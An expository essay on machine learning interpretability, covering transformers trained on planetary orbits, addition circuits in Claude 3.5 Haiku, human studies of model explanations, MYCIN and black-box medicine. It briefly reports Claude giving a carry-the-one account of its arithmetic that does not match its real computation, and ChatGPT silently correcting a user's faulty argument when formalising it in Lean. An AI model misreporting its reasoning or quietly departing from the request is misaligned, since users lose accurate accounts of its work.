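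They also retrained it to predict the force itself. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. They then used a larger set of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. Five samples of the transformer's predictions produced five different laws of gravity, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A simple method given the true states produced Newton's law all five times. The cosines themselves mean little, because symbolic regression always returns some formula. It matters more that the formula changed with every sample and never resembled Newton's.

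One could object that no model could work out the force from the orbit alone, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit in these simulations. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true force values from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect the motion, and the resulting law was still wrong.

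A smaller test used the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data included plenty about Newton. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions and the force values for ten of them, but the prompt didn't say that the values were forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the other positions were poor. Five solar systems are too few for a firm conclusion, and newer models may do better.

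In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says his team asked only whether models have so far gone from predicting well to learning the rules, not whether they can. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that a transformer can learn the rules if researchers change how it receives the data.

Liu and colleagues first examined how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin had its own list of numbers, which was random before training. The transformer therefore had to learn from examples that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly. The best linear reading of a planet's position from these lists had an R² of 0.86. A network with a poor map of space cannot calculate distances well, and Newton's law depends on distance. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on a simpler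 problem, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

They then gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to stop small errors from building up. This alone did not produce Newton's law. The result depended on how many past positions the transformer could see:

| Past positions | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
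|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The reason is clear from a standard approximation, in which Δt is the time between positions:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A transformer that sees two positions has everything in this formula except the acceleration (the force divided by the planet's mass), which it has to calculate. One that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Fitting the ellipse also gave better long-range predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the two transformers on accuracy would therefore have meant picking the one that did not use forces.

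Liu and colleagues relied on already knowing the answer to get this result. They restricted the model to two positions because Newton's equation needs only two, and they probed for forces because they knew that forces mattered. All their planets also orbited the same sun. The stars in Vafa and colleagues' data had different masses, and two positions are not enough to work out a star's mass, so restricting the model to two positions would probably fail there.

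The transformer that fitted ellipses also used a familiar method. Any astronomer would recognise Kepler's ellipses as a true rule, and they are a good explanation of where a planet will be next month. But they can't be used to predict what would happen if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, as Newton's law can.

### Adding 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by starting with the ones: 6 + 9 = 15, so they write 5 and carry 1. Then they add the tens, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and get 95. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the same answer without writing out any steps. It uses two paths at the same time:

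- On the rough path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for "the sum is about 92".
- On the exact path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. It never carries a 1. The rough path can be off by a few units without affecting the answer, because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart.

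When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. The school method justifies the answer, since it does give 95, but it is not a faithful explanation of how the model got it. If the model ever answered 85, a person who believed its description would assume that it had failed to carry the 1, when the real fault might be a rough estimate that was too low.

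The researchers also checked that the features affect the output. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in some text with no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36, and the feature helped the model predict that year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

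The account of 36 + 59 is still incomplete. *Circuit Tracing* introduces the method, in which researchers trace the steps through a replacement model whose more readable components approximate parts of the original. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the original model. A person needs several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

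### Clock arithmetic

A network can also learn an exact method. The best-known example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer had learned to do this by turning the numbers into angles and adding the angles.

On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network can store an angle as its cosine and sine, and add two angles with the usual formulas from trigonometry:

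cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 240° and 180°, these give

cos(a + b) = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sin(a + b) = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

which are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network compares this direction with the direction of each possible answer and chooses the best match. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied did this with several clocks running at different speeds, which made the right answer stand out more.

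This method works for every pair of numbers, so the transformer had learned modular addition. Few people would add this way, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow the explanation. Finding the explanation was much harder, and the researchers could recognise the method only because mathematicians already had sines and cosines.

Larger models seem to use related methods. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that language models place numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and add them with a form of the clock method. The line could provide a number's rough size, and a circle that repeats every ten numbers could provide its last digit, much like the two paths in Claude. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of networks, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6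 to get 14, and turning 14 into February. The model appears to use the same internal mechanism for several tasks that resemble addition.

### Why some networks learn the rule and others do not

One difference between these tasks is how well a network can do using only part of the rule. In the welfare experiment, one failed condition was enough to reject a claim, so a network could do well by checking only some of the conditions. In modular addition, every result is equally likely if only one of the two numbers is known, so a network has to use both. A network that only memorises the pairs it was trained on will fail on new ones.

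Steging and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They reduced the benefit to the two conditions that networks had missed, age and distance, and removed the irrelevant items. Networks then learned both conditions with at least 98% accuracy, even when the training claims failed at random. With only two conditions, many of the ineligible claims fail just one, so a network that ignores either condition makes many mistakes.

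Vafa and colleagues found a similar effect with the board game Othello. Networks they trained on the moves of many games almost always suggested legal moves. When they retrained a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got some of the pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. A network can predict legal moves without distinguishing between boards that allow the same moves.

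The length of training matters too, but longer is not always better. In the work by Nanda and colleagues, the transformer first memorised its training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. Training also penalised large weights, which favours a compact general method over a long list of memorised answers. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers on small amounts of data, the map of positions improved at first, then got worse as the transformers began to overfit, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones.

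## Why does seeing what a model computes not make people understand it?

Researchers could explain the clock method because it has a short description in trigonometry, which many people already know. Without such a description, a person who looks inside a model sees a lot of accurate detail and has to work out what it means. In experiments, people often get this wrong but feel confident.

### What people want when they ask why

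Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He drew four main conclusions:

- People want a contrast. They ask why one thing happened instead of another, which he calls the foil.
- They expect one or two causes, selected from a list that may be endless, and biases affect the selection.
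- They find causes more convincing than probabilities. A statistical pattern doesn't satisfy them unless they also hear what lies behind it.
- Explaining is social, so a good explainer takes account of what the listener already believes.

What counts as an answer depends on the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) gives the example of a mother who asks her son why he ate his brother's dessert. "Because I was hungry" may be true, but she wants to know why he didn't leave his brother's share alone. Similarly, the family of the patient with an 18% risk may be comparing the patient with a neighbour who had pneumonia and went home. A doctor who expected a risk of 5% wants to know what raised it to 18%. A printout of the network's 81 numbers doesn't give either of them a usable answer, although it contains the information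 the doctor wants.

*Explainable AI* (2017) points out that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the explainer needs to know only how the two cases differ. But a contrast makes an explanation shorter only if the listener has words for the difference. With CURB-65, if one patient scores a point more than another because she is confused, her confusion is the whole answer. In the pneumonia network, the same two patients may differ on all ten units, none of which has a name.

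### Detail and gist

Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, draws on fuzzy-trace theory. According to this theory, people store information in several forms at once, from a precise verbatim record of the details to the simple gist, or what the information means to them. The theory also holds that people prefer to decide using the least precise form that still separates the options. A doctor who sees a risk of 18% may think "high risk" and admit the patient without using the exact figure again.

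People need background knowledge to get the gist of what they see. In an example from Broniatowski, one program that sorts online behaviour into two groups is right 26.7% of the time and another is right 52.4% of the time. From the same figures, a novice would choose the second program, while a computer scientist would notice that 52.4% is hardly better than tossing a coin and that reversing every answer from the first program would make it right 73.3% of the time.

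A gist also depends on what people value. Broniatowski imagines a model that estimates a patient's chance of a bacterial infection at 5 to 10% and advises against antibiotics. A verbatim explanation would list the symptoms and their weights. He gives the gist as: antibiotics almost certainly won't help, and they could cause unpleasant side effects and harm others by promoting resistance. But he accepts that an experienced doctor might see the same figure, decide it is better to be safe, and prescribe antibiotics. So a designer who supplies the gist makes part of the decision for the doctor.

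### What the viewer has to work out

Most displays of a model's workings give people verbatim detail and leave them to work out the gist. For example, if a warehouse robot takes a long route to a shelf, a replay shows every turn, but the viewer still has to guess whether the robot was avoiding a wet floor, saving its battery or keeping out of another robot's way. An explanation such as "The direct aisle was blocked" would be much shorter and more informative.

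Activations are harder to read than a route because the viewer doesn't know which of them belong together. The pneumonia network's ten units form 45 pairs, and a layer of 1,000 units forms 499,500, not counting larger groups. Sarkar suggests that activations and weights may be at the wrong level of abstraction. Similarly, engineers can describe how water flows without tracking its particles, and a list of particles would not help them see the flow.

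Sarkar also describes explanations as lossy compression. People can absorb only so much, so an explanation of a fixed length has to leave out more as models grow. Model size is only part of the problem, because a network much smaller than the clock-arithmetic transformer could be harder to explain if its computation has no short description.

### Apartment prices with and without the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people make decisions. In four online experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, and most of these people had help from a model. In the first experiment, some of the 1,250 participants saw a formula with either two or eight inputs, and others saw only the predictions. The predictions were the same across these groups for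 nearly every apartment, so differences in people's answers came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

The two-input formula started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw it were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they passed Selbst and Barocas's test of mentally working out the outputs. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-input model with a hidden formula. Following the predictions more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than the participants.

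The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. The two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the model's price. People who could see the model's formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-input model, and some also saw a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among those who saw the message, people shown the formula did about as well as people who weren't. This fits the idea that people shown the formula had overlooked the layout, although "overload" seems a strong word for a formula with two inputs.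 Seeing how the bathrooms added to the price may instead have made the high price look reasonable, and the message could have corrected that too.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every apartment price themselves before they saw the model. Those who then saw its formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't. Asking doctors to write down their own view first would be a simple precaution, but someone would have to test it on doctors, because these participants were members of the public.

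### Feeling that one understands

Experts have this problem too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and gave each of them charts from one of two popular tools for explaining models. The researchers had planted six problems. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so the predicted chance of a high income jumped at 38.

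On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. Finding two of the six required little reading of the charts. Ten people doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work well today, and eight saw that 20 wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve it. On the other four problems, the participants succeeded 11 times out of a possible 44. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

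One of them noticed the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". In MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), Kaur said she was surprised to see people make up stories to justify oddities in the data.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, which made the least important inputs appear the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model just as ready for use.

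People seem to feel that they understand something when they can tell a plausible story about it, but a test of understanding checks whether the story gives the right answer in a new case. Data scientists can easily think of reasons why income might depend on age, so their knowledge can make a false pattern in a chart more convincing, and nothing in the chart shows that they have misread it.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) report 19 studies with 950 people on explanations of image classifiers. Some participants saw one prediction at a time with a saliency map, a picture marking the parts of the input that most influenced the output. When the maps came from Grad-CAM, a common method, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions about birds and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so the maps did little to help them tell the two apart. Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in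 wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. But they had no comparison group without maps, so a general trust in computers would explain it equally well.

In another task, participants saw maps for four possible answers and had to choose the correct one. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the model was wrong, they could still identify its choice 53.6% of the time. The maps helped participants identify which answer the model had chosen but barely helped them judge whether that answer was right.

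Kim and colleagues also tested ProtoTree, a model designed to be readable. It compares parts of a picture with patches from its training pictures and follows a tree of yes-or-no decisions. Participants understood the logic of a simple decision tree, answering 86.5% of questions about one correctly. But their ratings of how alike the patches looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's. They could follow the steps from a match to the answer without seeing why the model scored the part as a match.

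After hearing how the method worked, participants across the studies rated their understanding at 3.7, where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The rating was 3.8 after the task and fell to 3.5 once they saw their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better. Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2% more accurate, or 10.9% more accurate when the stakes were high.

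### A familiar word for an unfamiliar feature

Labels can also introduce confirmation bias. *ConceptViz* (2025) presents a tool for exploring the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models. In one example, a user looking for superheroes found a promising feature, but further checks showed that it was active for entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter and not for a traditional hero such as Hercules.

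A user who had settled on the label "superheroes" might have checked it with Batman and Spider-Man. Both "superheroes" and "entertainment franchises" predict that the feature will respond to them, so someone who thought the two labels equally likely should still think so after testing a hundred superheroes. Only cases where the labels predict different results, such as Harry Potter and Hercules, can show which is right, and the word "superheroes" does not bring those cases to mind.

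Ronge and colleagues point out that nothing in a sparse autoencoder limits how similar its features can be, so several features may also fit the same label.

Asking people whether a feature makes sense will not reveal these mistakes. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) showed participants pictures representing a feature and asked whether it was interpretable. They could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no", so two people could answer "yes" while thinking of different concepts.

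*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used a better test. It asked 21 people to look at five pictures that strongly activated a feature, describe what the feature responded to, and then predict its activations. The test covered only two features, one for bare tree branches and one for bodies of water, both easy to name. The researchers also removed the answers of people who gave vague or missing descriptions of both features. Those people were the most likely to have failed, so the remaining answers cannot show how often people find the right concept.

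Exploring features also takes time. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two-hour sessions in which participants had a presentation, a tutorial and some practice before spending 30 minutes exploring a model that sorts news articles. A developer looking for the cause of a model's mistakes could spare two hours, unlike a doctor with a patient waiting.

### When explanations have helped

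Explanations sometimes improve people's understanding, even by a strict test. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people to learn how an image classifier behaved. Participants studied 15 pictures with the classifier's answers, and most also saw saliency maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new pictures without maps. The researchers scored each type of map by dividing the accuracy of people who had studied it by the accuracy of those who had studied no maps.

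The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the end, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen none. Maps also helped with two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The best result with maps in the last round was 86.3%, compared with 78.6% without them. On a third task, with kit foxes and red foxes, none of the six types of map made a significant difference.

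Colin and colleagues think this is because a saliency map shows people where to look but not what to look for. When a map highlights the background, anyone can see the snow. If it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier is responding to their shape, size or colour. The maps were also less useful when the highlighted parts of the two kinds of picture looked more alike, which supports this explanation. The evidence comes from only three tasks, but the result makes sense because a map can help only if the viewer recognises what is in the marked area.

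Colin and colleagues found that more faithful maps were not more useful to people. They measured faithfulness in a standard way, by how much the classifier's score falls when someone removes the parts of the picture that a map marks as important. Some of the maps that did best on this measure helped people least, so a developer who chose a method by this measure alone could pick one that people cannot use.

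The form of an explanation also affects how well people understand it. Kaur and colleagues found that people read charts more accurately, and with less effort, when the model was a sum of separate curves, one for each input, than when the explanation came from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) returns to Miller's point about contrasts and proposes explanations that use the person's own likely reasoning as the contrast, so that people learn where their thinking went wrong and not only why the model's answer is right.

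In the apartment experiments, the formula also helped the researchers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came up with the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the formula that $350,000 per bathroom would give absurd prices for some layouts. They write that this would have been harder with a hidden model. The participants who failed to correct the price saw the same formula, but they were trying to price an apartment, while the researchers were looking for a case the model would get wrong.

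## Why do people expect explicit reasons in fields they designed, and is that fair?

Few people want their phone to explain how it recognised a face, since they couldn't explain how they recognise faces themselves. But they want to know why a hospital sent a patient home or why an office refused a benefit. In a 2021 column in Communications of the ACM, Subbarao Kambhampati attributed the difference to what people can already put into words.

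### From faces to rules

Kambhampati starts from the polymath Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Early AI programs could play chess and give expert advice because programmers could write down how to do these things. The programs were poor at recognising faces and spoken words because nobody could write down how to do that. Once the internet supplied enough labelled pictures and recordings, networks could instead learn from these examples and find patterns that no one had been able to describe.

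Kambhampati doesn't object to this, but he does object when researchers use the same approach where people already know the rules. One team trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, a puzzle whose rules are simple. He also says, on anecdotal evidence, that companies convert their standard operating procedures into training data so that a model can relearn them. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the procedures and insists on learning them by watching.

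If a doctor and a model share only raw data, the doctor can neither guide the model nor contest its decisions. Kambhampati's example is a commercially approved melanoma detector that could easily be misled by surgeons' ink marks next to harmless moles. Someone could tell a trainee to ignore the ink, but the detector's developers would have to collect pictures with and without ink, retrain it, and then test whether ink still misled it. Such tests matter because even Bench-Capon's better-trained networks got the pension ages wrong. Patients have the same problem as doctors. A patient can dispute a CURB-65 score by pointing out that someone misread her urea result, but she has nothing to dispute if the model only outputs "malignant".

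In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021), Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues add that exchanging only raw data, such as marked pictures or recordings of behaviour, is too much work for people. They suggest this may be why humans developed symbolic language. People even coin terms for mostly tacit skills, as basketball players do for set moves. The researchers propose letting a system keep its own internal representations and adding an interface that uses its users' concepts.

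### What written reasons do for a profession

A trainee can learn CURB-65 in an afternoon without seeing the hundreds of patients whose records went into it. A consultant can leave the scoring to a nurse and expect the same result. If one hospital transfers a patient with a score of 3, the next hospital knows roughly what the first one found. A reviewer can go through the five items a year later and say which one was wrong. Kambhampati makes the same point about civilisation in general, arguing that people got further than the many animals with sharper senses because people could pass on explicit knowledge.

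Patients use reasons too. Bjerring and Busch (2020) argue that black-box medicine conflicts with patient-centred care, in which doctor and patient share information and think a decision through together. A doctor who doesn't know the reasons for a black-box recommendation can't share them with the patient.

A written rule can help even if the people who apply it don't think that way. CURB-65 would be just as useful for teaching and review if experienced doctors judged most patients at a glance and worked out the score afterwards. Professions need reasons that other people can check and reuse, and such reasons are closer to justifications than to faithful explanations of how someone reached a decision.

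### MYCIN could print its rules but not the reasons for them

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections using only rules that people had written. Its builders hoped that explanations would persuade doctors to accept it. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote that experts are more likely to accept a program if it can explain its actions.

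In one consultation, MYCIN printed a question about whether a patient called J. Smith was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. A second WHY showed that this would help determine whether the patient had received steroids. A third produced Rule 543, which says that if

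- the infection is meningitis,
- only circumstantial evidence is available,
- the infection is bacterial, and
- the patient is receiving corticosteroids,

then there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The numbers are certainty factors, which combine how likely a cause is with how important it is to consider when choosing a treatment.

These answers were faithful, since MYCIN did use the rules it printed, and they were in words that doctors use. But when William Clancey tried to build a teaching program on top of MYCIN, he was surprised by how little the explanations helped students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he attributes this to what the rules leave out. For example, steroids weaken the immune response, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an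 infection. Rule 543 includes the steroids and the bacteria but not how they are connected.

An even simpler rule was that doctors shouldn't prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he understood every word of the rule but couldn't see why it was correct. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, the rule was nonintuitive, like the imaginary point for blood group B. It exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can decide that stained teeth are acceptable if a child is dying and no other drug will work, which she couldn't judge from the rule alone.

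Some of MYCIN's behaviour had a cause but no medical reason. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it could consider alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543) merely because someone had entered the rules in that order. A faithful explanation of why one question came before another would have cited the order of entry rather than any medical reason.

When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they consciously took. Clancey thinks experts skip these steps because the steps rarely change from one patient to the next. Wallis and Shortliffe likewise write that MYCIN's rules often omit mechanisms that experts know but a novice may need. For example, one rule recommended carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside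 but didn't mention that the two drugs work better together.

Adding reasons is hard because there is always another "why". Explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to chemical bonding. Clancey argues that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already understand, such as a drug doing visible harm. An explanation can be useful without being true. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research has since discredited this explanation, but it still helps students remember the sign.

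Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each one to a stage of infection, such as how the organism gets in or why it can grow. He advised against rewriting MYCIN to reason through these stages, because doctors often can't observe them and instead work them out from the diagnosis. A program that reasons in the most instructive way may therefore be worse at diagnosis.

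MYCIN is evidence that explicit rules are not enough to make a system understandable. By 1993, Clancey had concluded that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on how its design fits the practices of the people who use it.

### How much of these fields did people design?

Clancey sorted the justifications for MYCIN's rules into four kinds, two of which help to test Kambhampati's premise. Some rules are true by definition, and citing the definition is enough to explain them. For example, a drug that a patient swallows but absorbs poorly has not been "administered adequately", because doctors use that phrase to mean that enough of the drug reaches the body. Causal rules, such as the one about tetracycline, need much more explanation because they depend on what happens in the body, which people can't change by agreement.

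Law consists largely of rules that people can change. In Bench-Capon's invented benefit, women qualify at 60 because the rule sets the age at 60. Engineering, like medicine, mixes such rules with facts that people can't change. A committee can decide how much more than its expected load a bridge must be able to carry, but not the load at which a steel beam breaks.

This difference affects whether a written rule can show that a model is wrong. A legal rule settles what the right answer is, so a network that ignores a valid condition is wrong even if it scores 99%. But a medical rule can itself be wrong, as when CURB-65 badly underestimated the risk for some patients at the cancer centre described earlier. A learned model might have done better there, even if nobody could explain how. Kambhampati's argument is therefore strongest where people made the rules and weaker where they only recorded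 what they had found out. He partly allows for this by accepting that explicit knowledge may be only a starting point, which learning then refines. He calls combining explicit knowledge with learning an open problem.

The human-made parts of these fields also require tacit skill. A judge may have to decide whether a driver took reasonable care, which no statute can fully spell out, and an experienced engineer may suspect that a design is flawed before doing any calculations. Clancey's evidence comes only from physicians, but lawyers and engineers probably can't justify every rule they follow either.

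### Language models that take written instructions

Kambhampati complained, in a column written before ChatGPT existed, that learned systems can't take advice. His complaint is out of date for language models, because a hospital can now paste a guideline into the prompt and the model will often apply it. It still holds for a classifier that accepts only pictures.

Taking instructions does not make a model's internal reasoning readable. Claude 3.5 Haiku can follow a request to explain how it added 36 and 59, but it describes the school method, which it didn't use. A model may also return something other than what the user asked for. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. The task was to show that

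p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that relied on the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factors are wrong: at x = 0 they give −1, but p(0) is 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. This is helpful if the user wants a proof. But a user who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

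### Aspirin, lithium and the human mind

Some philosophers think that doctors should not demand reasons from a model if it is accurate enough. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, describes the standard that defenders of explanation have in mind, which comes from the computer scientist William Swartout. He wanted a system to show why its actions are reasonable given the principles of its field. MYCIN would fail this test, and according to London, much of medicine would too. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote his examples: doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though it is still uncertain why it works.

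London concludes that preferring a simpler model to a more accurate one, with no assurance of some other benefit, is "a lethal prejudice". If an opaque model makes the right diagnosis for 92 patients in 100 and a readable one for 90, choosing the readable model means two more wrong diagnoses for every 100 patients. London thinks patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard mention some support from citizens' juries, whose members were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

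The comparison with drugs has two weaknesses. First, a doctor who prescribes aspirin may not know how it works, but she can say that the patient has a headache and that aspirin relieves headaches. With an opaque diagnostic model, she can't tell which facts about the patient led to the conclusion. Second, researchers can test a drug by whether patients get better, but they mostly test a diagnostic model by whether its answers are right. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard stress that better accuracy does not guarantee better health, because much depends on what doctors, patients and insurers do with the output. London's comparison therefore works best for a model that has gone through trials like those for a drug.

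John Zerilli and colleagues made a different argument in a 2019 paper on whether people apply a double standard to algorithms. They pointed out that people are often mistaken about their own motives and hide this, even from themselves, by inventing reasons afterwards. The physicians who couldn't justify their own rules are good evidence for this. On their view, doctors have no more cause to worry about an opaque model than about an opaque colleague.

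The charge of a double standard is fair against anyone who wants a faithful account of a model's computation but accepts a plausible justification from a doctor, though not against someone who asks for a justification in both cases. A doctor who can't report how she reached a decision can still show that the patient scored 3 on CURB-65, a pneumonia severity score, and she can do the same when a model prompted the decision. There is also a practical reason to ask more of the model, because one doctor's bad habit affects her own patients, while a hidden fault in a model, such as reliance on the scanner's resolution, affects patients at every hospital that uses it.

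Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that a doctor has good grounds to trust the results of an opaque algorithm if there is enough evidence that it is reliable. They did not think this was enough for her to act on a result, because she still has to consider what is best for the patient. This distinction seems sensible, but it leaves her with a difficulty when the model's result conflicts with her own judgment, because a reliability figure describes many patients and doesn't show whether this one is an exception.

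### What readable models cost

London's argument depends on readable models being less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed this in 2019. As Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard report, she argued that simpler models can match deep networks when the data consist of naturally meaningful items, as medical data often do. A readable model may even be more accurate, because developers can see its flaws and fix them in the next version. She would allow an opaque model in high-stakes decisions only if someone has shown that no readable model can be as accurate.

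Rudin thinks people could replace a model like the pneumonia network, which works from doctors' own measurements, with a readable one. Chest X-rays are a harder case, though Rudin and Joanna Radin cite studies in which researchers made image models more readable without losing much accuracy. They also suggest that a readable model may always be possible, which is a guess. Rudin's rule about the burden of proof is reasonable even if that guess is wrong.

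Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend readable models even if they are less accurate. People often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a small mistake, especially if they are experts or the algorithm seems opaque. Suppose doctors are right for 80 patients in 100 without help. If they use the opaque model above for half of their patients, they will be right for 0.5 × 92 + 0.5 × 80 = 86 in 100. If they use the readable model for nine patients in ten, they will be right for 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89 in 100.

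These figures are made up, and they assume that doctors follow a model whenever they use it. In the apartment experiments, people who saw a short formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw only its predictions. Trials would have to show whether readable models help doctors in practice. The argument also gives developers a reason to respect doctors' preferences, but it doesn't show that those preferences are right. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept this, and say that these preferences would matter to designers even if they were prejudices.

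Hatherley and his colleagues were sceptical of post-hoc explanations. They said that such explanations can only approximate an opaque model and may give a doctor who disagrees with the model little reason to change her mind. They also complained that research on explainable AI had neglected justification. Three years later, Hatherley and two other colleagues defended post-hoc explanations on the grounds that justification is important.

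### Proofs that a computer has checked

If reliability were all people wanted from reasons, a computer-checked proof should satisfy everyone. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an internal model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

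Checking matters. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the ones without a Lean version.

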